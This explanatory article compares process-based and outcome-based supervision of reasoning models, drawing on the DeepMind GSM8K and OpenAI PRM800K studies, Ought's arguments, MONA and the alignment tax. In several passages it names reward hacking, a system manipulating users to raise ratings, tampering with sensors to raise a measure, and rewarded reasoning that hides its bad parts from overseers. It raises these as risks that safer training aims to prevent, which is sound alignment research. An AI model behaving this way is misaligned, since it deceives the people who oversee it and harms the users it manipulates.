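# Process-based and outcome-based supervision and the evidence on their relative cost

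## What it means to reward steps or answers, and what either costs

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving training feedback to an AI model that works through a problem in steps. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, based on the step itself rather than what it leads to. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Many AI safety researchers have favoured process supervision because a person who checks the steps can reject a bad method even when it happens to produce a good result. Since 2025, however, outcome supervision has been the leading published method for training reasoning models, which are language models trained to write at length before answering.

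Feedback on steps takes more work to produce than feedback on answers, and it may limit what a model can learn. Feedback on answers takes almost no work where an answer key exists, but many tasks have none. Developers under competitive pressure will weigh these differences carefully, so anyone who wants them to choose the safer method has to know what they would give up by choosing it.

### How a solution gets a score

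A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. When it solves a word problem in steps, it writes intermediate results that it can use later, instead of having to produce the answer at once. This intermediate reasoning is called the chain of thought. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) put each step on its own line and treated the model as a policy, a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. Because the draws are random, the same problem can yield a different attempt each time. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

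A few lines of code can score an attempt at a school arithmetic problem by comparing its last number with the answer key. Where no such check exists, or a finer judgement would help, developers train a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model, that reads a problem and a response and returns a numerical score.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the whole solution reaches the right result, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the DeepMind study, both models had the same form and predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. Only their training labels differed. For the ORM, the researchers labeled every step according to whether the final answer was correct. For the PRM, human annotators read the solution and judged whether the steps so far were correct.

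Comparing whole solutions takes one number per solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, multiplied the PRM's step scores together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct, so the product estimates the probability that all steps are correct. A single low pᵢ makes the whole score low, even if the others are high. The ORM's score is its prediction at the end of the solution.

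Developers use these scores in two ways. The first is best-of-N, in which they sample N solutions to a problem and keep the one the reward model ranks highest. This doesn't change the model that writes the solutions, but it requires N attempts per question. Best-of-N also tests the reward model, since a better one picks a correct solution more often. Lightman and colleagues ran their comparison this way and did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. Researchers still use the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, reports accuracy averaged over N of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

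The scores can also train the model itself, through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that well-rewarded attempts become more probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used version that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

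Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training pushes the first two up and the last two down. No reward model is necessary here. When the reward comes straight from an automatic check of the final result, the method is outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning.

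Training a model on a score is riskier than using the score to choose among its solutions. Best-of-N can pick a solution that fools the scorer, but only if one turns up among the N samples. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common with each round of training. A model is reward hacking when it gains a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

### A right answer from a wrong step

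In an invented problem, a greengrocer has 2 boxes, each holding 2 bags of 5 apples. She sells 3 apples. How many does she have left? The answer is 17. Here are three attempts.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 boxes and 2 bags make 2 + 2 = 4 bags | 4 × 5 = 20 apples | 20 − 3 = 17 | 1 | wrong from step 1 |
| B | 2 boxes of 2 bags make 2 × 2 = 4 bags | 4 × 5 = 20 apples | 20 − 3 = 16 | 0 | right, right, wrong |
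| C | 2 boxes of 2 bags make 2 × 2 = 4 bags | 4 × 5 = 20 apples | 20 − 3 = 17 | 1 | right, right, right |

Attempt A adds boxes to bags, which makes no sense, but it still reaches the correct answer because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. Outcome supervision therefore gives A the same reward as C, and reinforcement learning on that reward would strengthen the habit of adding as well as multiplying. With 3 boxes, adding gives 5 bags instead of 6. Attempt B uses a sound method but earns no reward because it makes a subtraction error at the end.

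Process supervision reverses the order of A and B. The DeepMind annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and the researchers labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. By that rule A gets no credit for any step, although the arithmetic in its second and third lines is correct, and B gets credit for two steps out of three. A PRM trained on such labels might give A's steps probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, for a product of 0.16, and C's steps 0.95 each, for a product of 0.86. Best-of-N would then return C.

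Cases like A do occur. Uesato and colleagues show a solution that reaches the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Lightman and colleagues point out that automatic grading marks every such solution as correct, so an ORM learns from some mislabeled examples.

Two error rates measure answers and reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems for which the final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. For example, if one of three solutions to separate problems has a wrong answer, and one of the other two reaches the right answer but contains a wrong step, final-answer error is one in three and trace error is one in two. Uesato and colleagues restrict trace error to correct answers for safety, because checking the final answer filters out solutions with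 wrong answers but not bad solutions with correct ones.

Step labels also carry more information about failures. Lightman and colleagues note that for a correct solution, both methods indicate that every step is right. For a failed one, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, which is true of nearly every solution when a model attempts hard problems, while step labels also show where the mistake is. By this reasoning, process supervision might teach faster as well as more safely.

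### Ought's spectrum and its two claims

The distinction applies well beyond arithmetic. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, engineers optimise a whole system against a measured result without asking what its parts are doing. At the other, people divide a task into pieces they understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece. Ought argues that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way, because they had a well-understood plan and well-understood modules but no record of similar telescopes to go by.

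Their business adviser shows the whole range. Suppose a company wants an AI system to advise on trades, product launches and hiring.

- In the outcome-based version, developers train the system on business returns or some other long-term measure, and it learns to prefer whatever looked good in hindsight.
- In the process-based version, the system learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and the supervisor has AI tools for examining each decision thoroughly beforehand.
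- In between, the system still imitates choices that people made in advance, but a prediction of the long-term measure decides among options that look about equally good.

In the middle version, the measured result has influence, but only over options that a person would already have accepted. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere in this middle.

One of Ought's two arguments for process-based supervision is that it works where no one can measure the outcome, or can measure it only decades later, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. Outcome data is plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so if developers can train only on outcomes, AI will get good at those tasks first. Ought wanted AI to help at least as much with slow, important questions as with quick ones.

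The other claim is that supervising the process is safer. Any outcome measure is a stand-in for what people want, and it cannot fully separate results that are good from results that seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the measure. Ought argued that if tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution raises it more easily than honest work does, a system will eventually do that. There is much less room for this when people understand what each part of the system does and have checked the arguments for relying on it. The claim has drawn objections, mainly about whether steps that look good are actually good.

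Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that training a whole system end to end can almost always give a better result on any single metric. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and dropped them for end-to-end training. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based and outcome-based supervision were both self-reinforcing, because a field that has built its tools around one finds it hard to leave. They thought this lock-in was much stronger for outcome-based supervision. If process feedback produced impressive results, research habits might shift towards it.

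### Three practices under one name

"Process supervision" now refers to at least three practices, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The oldest form of process-based supervision in this literature is grading the steps of a written solution, as in the DeepMind and OpenAI studies. The solution is itself the product, which a student may read, so a wrong line is a defect even if the answer is right.

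Grading a model's private chain of thought is a different practice. Reasoning models write a long working text before they reply, and the user may never read it. Safety teams want to read this text for evidence of how the model reached its answer, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could make that evidence less reliable. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not match the computation inside the network. A high grade is therefore much weaker evidence about the computation than about the text.

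The remaining practice is approving an agent's actions without regard to their results. An agent here is a model that acts over several turns, for instance by running code or sending messages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the clearest formulation; the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

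rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

that is, the present reward plus all later ones, with γ a discount between 0 and 1. Under MONA it learns to maximise only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer supplies the foresight. An action that sets up some later trick earns nothing from the trick's success, because later rewards never flow back to it.

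The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" can mislead, because a developer can reward every step and still run ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole sequence. In that case, Farquhar and colleagues argue, the agent has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and also produces a high outcome reward, which may mean hiding the bad part better. Their stricter version of process supervision also requires that approval not depend on the observed consequences of the action. This rules out scoring a step by completing the attempt and checking the result. Researchers often label steps in mathematics this way because it needs no annotators. They sample many rollouts from a partial solution and count how many reach the right answer, which gives every step a score based on outcomes.

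These differences have confused specialists too. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports that he misunderstood what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, meant by the phrase, and that he discovered this only after many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread. Byrnes later added a note that the idea is also called MONA.

### The alignment tax and the five parts of cost

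Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax", which an entry on the online forum LessWrong defines as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned (that it does what its designers intend) compared with building an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developer time, computation or lost performance as well as money. If there were no tax, a developer would have no reason to deploy the unaligned system, whereas at the maximum tax alignment would destroy all performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is expected to fall somewhere in between. The entry also describes two responses from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which are to find developers or governments willing to pay the tax, or to do research that reduces it.

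The tax can also be negative, when the safer method performs better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found both positive and negative taxes in one experiment. When they added a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour before Python coding problems, smaller models did significantly worse, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. So a tax measured on one model may not hold for a larger one. Lightman and colleagues claimed in 2023 that process supervision has a negative tax. They expected this to encourage its adoption, since pressure to deploy the most capable model discourages the use of methods that make models worse.

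*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance-competitiveness (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost-competitiveness (how cheaply one can build and run it) and date-competitiveness (how soon it can exist). A safer method can be competitive in one of these ways but not another. For example, if step labels make a better model but take a year to collect, the developer is competitive on performance but not on date.

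The cost of process and outcome supervision can usefully be divided into five parts: human labels, computation, final-answer performance, the highest achievable performance and the range of tasks covered.

Human labels are the most visible expense of judging steps. On the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, supervising final answers took 1 to 4 label tokens per question, while supervising with full worked solutions took hundreds. Annotators who mark individual steps must also understand the subject. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of step labels into human annotation, automated labelling and mixtures of the two. It finds a trade-off between accuracy and scale across these sources, with human labels being accurate but scarce.

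Saving on human annotators shifts some of the expense to computation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labelling by repeated sampling as computationally expensive and adds that the labels can diverge from whether a step is correct. Scoring steps may also take more computation than scoring answers. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an outcome reward model reads a finished response once, whereas a process reward model may need several passes or a tree search. The extra scoring computation is avoidable, though, as Lightman and colleagues got all their step scores from a single pass over the whole solution. The heavy computation comes from making the labels and from any search that compares candidates at each step.

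Final-answer performance is how often the trained system, alone or with its reward model, gets the answer right on a given test. Most studies report this number. The 2023 claim of a negative tax is based on it, so that claim does not account for the cost of the labels. Trace error should be reported too, because two methods can get similar numbers of answers right while one makes far more reasoning errors.

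Step rewards can limit how capable a model becomes, because they are only as good as the judge who gives them. Yang and colleagues observe that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and that once tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may need help from models to find the errors. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the limit with a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, the 37th of the second game, baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Still, the limit can be higher than the overseer's own skill, since judging a plan is easier than devising and executing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under perfect optimisation, training on an expert's estimates of future value does at least as well as imitating that expert.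 Outcome rewards have no such limit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. Where the outcome measure has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer often cannot tell which.

Outcome supervision looks weakest in the range of tasks it covers. Yang and colleagues note that automatic checks work for mathematics, where a known solution exists, and for code, which a computer can run. Creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work may have several good results whose quality depends on context or on consequences much later. Ought's first claim was that process methods can work where those checks cannot. But process methods also have gaps wherever people cannot judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a developer can optimise directly for low power consumption and small chip area,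 while supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge.

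## Grade-school word problems (DeepMind, 2022)

The DeepMind study was the first direct comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. Most earlier comparisons used algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists of numbers, where a program can generate every correct step. Uesato and colleagues wanted to study reasoning that a person would have to read. They found that the two kinds of supervision produced about equally accurate final answers, but the model that had learned from answers alone made many more mistakes in its reasoning steps.

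### The problems and the training methods

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI had human workers write (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The workers also wrote a solution to each problem in their own words, which a model can imitate. The answers are whole numbers, so a program can grade them by matching text. Uesato and colleagues trained on 7,118 of the problems and tested on 1,319.

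Every system started from the same 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model. With five worked examples in its prompt and no further training, this model got 41.5% of the test problems wrong, even when its answer to each problem was the most common one among 96 attempts. The researchers then trained it in several ways.

Imitation (supervised fine-tuning, in the paper's terms) trains the model to reproduce the human solutions word for word. Uesato and colleagues class this as process supervision because the human solution specifies every step, although nobody grades the model's own steps.

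Final-answer training is a simple form of outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning. The prompted model writes 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discards those with the wrong final number, and the model trains on the rest. The researchers ran five rounds of this. The only human-written steps the method uses are in the five examples in the prompt.

The other two methods replace the answer check with a reward model. With the ORM, the model writes 96 complete solutions and learns from the highest-scoring one. With the PRM, it writes 96 candidates for the next line, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there until it reaches an answer or has written 15 lines. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned by imitation, so some systems combine both kinds of supervision.

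### Where the step labels came from

To choose annotators to judge steps for the PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in a few solutions where three of the authors agreed on the answer, and 21 passed. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right answer. Each annotator saw the problem, the GSM8K solution and the model's solution.

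Because their budget was limited, the researchers collected labels only on problems where the imitation model's most common answer was wrong, using three solutions per problem. They gave a fifth of the problems to more than one annotator and dropped the work of four annotators who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. They initially asked annotators to rewrite the faulty step as well, but stopped because they could not specify the task precisely enough.

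Because this dataset is small for training a reward model, the PRM started from the trained ORM, which had already learned from 96 solutions to every training problem. The comparison between the PRM and the ORM is therefore between an ORM trained further on some human step labels and the same ORM without them.

### Final answers came out nearly level

Each system wrote 96 solutions to each test question and returned one. Without a reward model, it found the most common final answer and returned a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, it added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, then returned the highest-scoring solution for the answer with the largest total. For example, if three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two reach 15 with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, a majority vote returns 12 and the reward-weighted vote returns 15.

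| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final-answer training | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
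| Final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Training on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then training on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then training on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Imitation beat final-answer training by 1.2 percentage points under a majority vote, or about 16 of the 1,319 test problems, and by 1.8 points when an ORM chose the answer. Both gaps are small compared with the improvement that the ORM brought to either model. The best system got 12.7% of answers wrong, against 16.8% for the best earlier result. It combined the two kinds of supervision by first imitating human solutions and then training on the scores of a reward model that had learned from final answers. Replacing the ORM with the PRM made no clear difference.

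The near-tie depends on the models having 96 attempts per question. When they wrote a single solution, choosing the most probable token each time, final-answer training did better, with 36.4% error against 41.1% for imitation. The reinforcement-learning results may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the best of five training rounds by final-answer error on the test set.

The 2022 accuracy levels are now out of date. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports 93.8% accuracy on GSM8K, by majority vote over eight solutions, for a model a tenth the size of DeepMind's. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites 96.8% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The 2022 differences between methods that started from the same model are still useful.

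None of the methods clearly did better than the others on harder problems. When the researchers tested their systems, without further training, on pre-algebra questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, error rates ranged from 63% to 68%, with no pattern by type of supervision.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

The methods differ much more in trace error. Under a majority vote, 19.8% of the correct answers from final-answer training had at least one wrong step in their reasoning, compared with 11.4% for imitation. When an ORM chose the answer, the rates were 12.4% and 4.4%.

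The face-mask solution mentioned earlier came from the model with final-answer training. The problem asks how many masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In its second line, which would teach a pupil nothing, it writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12.

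Uesato and colleagues picked that example because it was bad, but they also printed five randomly chosen trace errors from the same model. In one, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels, and the shore is 80 feet away. The model writes that the boat takes on 0.2 litres every ten feet and 1.6 litres by the time it lands, then gives the correct final answer, 16. The labels in the sample are noisy, though. Uesato and colleagues would have accepted one of the five traces, where an annotator had objected to a blank line. In another, the flagged line contains the right sum with a tiny rounding error from the calculator.

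The ranges in the table give a better idea of this noise. For each system, two people rated each of about 200 solutions with correct final answers. The low end of a range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, the high end counts it if either did, and the headline figure is the average of the two. For final-answer training under a majority vote, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions and only one did in another 23.8%, about three times as many.

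The raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34. Most solutions were sound, so two raters labeling solutions at random in the same proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a fairly obvious mistake, whereas a mistake that doesn't change the answer can be subtle.

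The trace error ranges for imitation and final-answer training overlap, but the two ends of each range apply different standards, so it makes more sense to compare low end with low end and high end with high end. With majority voting, imitation has the lower error rate on both, at 4.8% against 7.9% and 18.0% against 31.7%. It also does better on both when an ORM chooses the answer. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly secure, but its size is not, since the majority-vote gap on the strict count is only about six solutions in 200. The results don't support ranking the best systems, whose trace error rates are between 3.4% and 3.8%.

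Uesato and colleagues also let the systems decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When the imitation model with a PRM declined 30% of questions, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the rest, roughly a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold for the model with final-answer training. Uesato and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reward model can better identify which answers to trust when sound steps and right answers tend to occur together.

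### An answer-trained judge that matched the step labels

Adding an ORM reduced trace error even though the ORM had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that, on solutions it had not trained on, its predictions for each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

The greengrocer's attempt B partly explains this. Its first two steps are right and the third is wrong, so outcome labels mark all three steps as incorrect, while step labels mark only the last. After two steps, the ORM has only correct work to evaluate, and similar openings in its training data often led to right answers. It will therefore tend to predict "correct", which matches the step label and contradicts the outcome label. Any solution that goes wrong late will widen the gap similarly.

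That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps. To match the step labels more often than the outcome labels, the ORM must have rejected most of those solutions, even though its training labels marked such solutions as correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a language model can recognise a good step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare. The drop in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% supports this, since trace error covers only solutions with right answers, and a judge that checked only the answer couldn't choose among them.

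The same effect may explain why training on ORM scores did better than training on the answers directly. Starting from the prompted model, training on ORM scores lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. Cobbe and colleagues had guessed at something similar in 2021, when a reward model that made a prediction after every token eventually outperformed one that predicted only at the end. They thought the extra predictions pushed it to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But they also found that a small reward model could rank a much larger model's solutions well, and took this as a sign that it often relied on coarse heuristics.

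Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics. Wrong steps in a maths problem seldom lead to the right answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers learns to detect right steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would learn to give manipulation high scores. Uesato and colleagues also argued that process feedback removes the incentive to tamper with ratings and that its competitiveness depends on better human understanding, but they based these wider arguments on cases like this one, not on the GSM8K results.

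Later evidence suggests that the condition holds less often as problems get harder, even within mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level training check solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets with Olympiad-level problems. These rates exclude the roughly 30% of solutions on which the annotators could not agree.

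Newer models still have this problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer. Choosing among more solutions helped on GSM8K, but it doesn't reliably help on hard problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gap between automatic and human grading persisted however many solutions the models sampled.

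*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the most direct follow-up to the ORM result, trained a judge to write out its checking, mark each step, and then say whether the whole solution was correct, and rewarded only that last verdict. The judge was tested on ProcessBench, where the score combines how often a judge locates the first mistake with how often it passes a solution with no mistakes. Training on about 3,200 labelled solutions raised the score of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 63.8 to 77.7. The same model gained 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without writing any reasoning first. Two older methods that also learn step scores from answer labels reached only 45.3 and 41.5, with 197,000 labelled solutions each.

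A judge can learn to find wrong steps from answers alone, but not under all conditions. On tasks where an agent uses tools, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it left something out, and then there may be no wrong step to find. With one weaker starting model, the verdicts on whole solutions kept improving while the step judgements peaked early and then got worse, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut to the verdict.

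### Which method used less data

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision reached final-answer error similar to that of process supervision with less label supervision. Lightman and colleagues, describing the same study in 2023, wrote that process supervision achieved similar results "with less data". Both statements can be true because they appear to refer to different quantities.

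Uesato and colleagues counted what people have to write to train the model that solves the problems. The final answers to 7,118 questions, at 1 to 4 tokens each, total at most about 28,000 tokens, while the worked solutions total roughly 1.4 million if they average 200 tokens each. The DeepMind team did not pay for the worked solutions because GSM8K already included them, but a developer in a new subject would have to.

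Lightman and colleagues were interested in reward models, for which the natural unit of data is the labelled solution. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000 solutions. The human labels for the process reward model (PRM) covered 1,560 solutions. By this count, process supervision used less than a four-hundredth of the data and did about as well.

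However, a program labelled the ORM's 683,000 solutions by comparing numbers, whereas trained annotators had to read the PRM's 1,560 line by line, with a reference solution beside them. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so it benefited from the larger dataset. Using fewer labelled solutions therefore did not reduce the human work. Lightman and colleagues explain the tie by saying that a little process supervision is worth about as much as a lot of outcome supervision, and they collected enough step labels to compare the two when both were plentiful.

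## Competition mathematics (OpenAI, 2023)

In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a comparison that used 75,000 labelled solutions to much harder problems than DeepMind's, which had used 1,560. The two methods had tied in DeepMind's comparison, but in OpenAI's the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and the ORM for 72.4%. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision, which they already considered safer, also performs better.

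### The problems and the model that solved them

The problems come from MATH, the dataset that also supplied DeepMind's pre-algebra questions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One problem asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because two yellows make one pair and two different colours make six more. Each answer is in a marked box and follows fixed formatting rules, so a program can grade it.

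The best model of 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The researchers estimated that, on existing trends, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. However, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a majority vote over eight attempts. OpenAI's 2023 scores are therefore dated, and only the differences between its methods still matter.

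A single model, the generator, wrote every solution in OpenAI's main experiment. The researchers started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict the next token, and trained it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make it write one step per line, they prompted it to solve training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and trained it on those once. They meant this to teach the format and no new skill. They did not train the generator further, so the results measure how well a judge chooses among its solutions.

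### 800,000 judgements of single steps

The judges were trained on ratings from human labellers. Each labeller saw a problem, its correct final answer and a solution from the generator, and rated the solution's steps in order. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. DeepMind had shown its annotators a reference solution, but OpenAI withheld one so that labellers would not favour a particular route.

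Labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative. One problem in the released data is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). In one solution, the labeller rated the first two steps neutral, since they only state the goal and a plan. The third step equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller rated it negative. The labeller did not rate the remaining thirteen steps, which end in a wrong answer of 320,000 (the correct answer is 40,000).

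Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake for two reasons. It kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since the step labels then add only the location of that mistake. It also kept labelling costs down. Someone without an answer key must look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking the first one takes little extra work.

The finished dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers had collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and discarded about a quarter because they served only for quality control or the labeller could not finish the task. Before starting, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers included test questions throughout the work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far.

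At first, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own when all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these. The researchers worked in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds and using the new version to choose the next batch. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because most failed solutions begin with correct steps.

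### From step scores to a choice

The researchers counted neutral steps as correct when they multiplied the PRM's step probabilities. Take two solutions of three steps each:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.392

Best-of-N returns the first, although the PRM is more confident about two steps of the second.

Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. A sound solution of 20 steps, each scored 0.95, scores only 0.358 overall, which is below the second solution above. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this, but it solved 77.6% of the test problems, compared with 78.2% for the product. Counting neutral steps as wrong gave 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the lowest score. The four results differ by at most four problems on a test of 500.

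### What the reward models found

The generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each method chose one. Lightman and colleagues then ran the same judges, without further training, on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. These tests came out after OpenAI had compiled the model's pretraining data. For each of these problems, each method chose among 100 solutions.

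| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| AP and AMC together | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model (PRM) beat the outcome reward model (ORM) by 5.8 percentage points, or 29 problems. On the newer exams it led by 9.1 points, though the individual tests are small. The ORM, which was trained on final answers, transferred poorly to neighbouring subjects and did worse than a plain majority vote on all three AP exams. Its small overall advantage over voting came entirely from the AMC questions.

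The PRM led at every value of N, and its lead on MATH grew as N increased. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution to a hard problem, but also a wrong one that the reward model rates as correct. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's success rate fell slightly as N rose, while the PRM's did not. One example that Lightman and colleagues chose to showcase the PRM is simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, roughly two in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

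The PRM also made mistakes, such as accepting a wrong count in a probability problem. Alice and Bob have identical bags, each holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways for Bob to return a ball of the same colour and answered 1/6. Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

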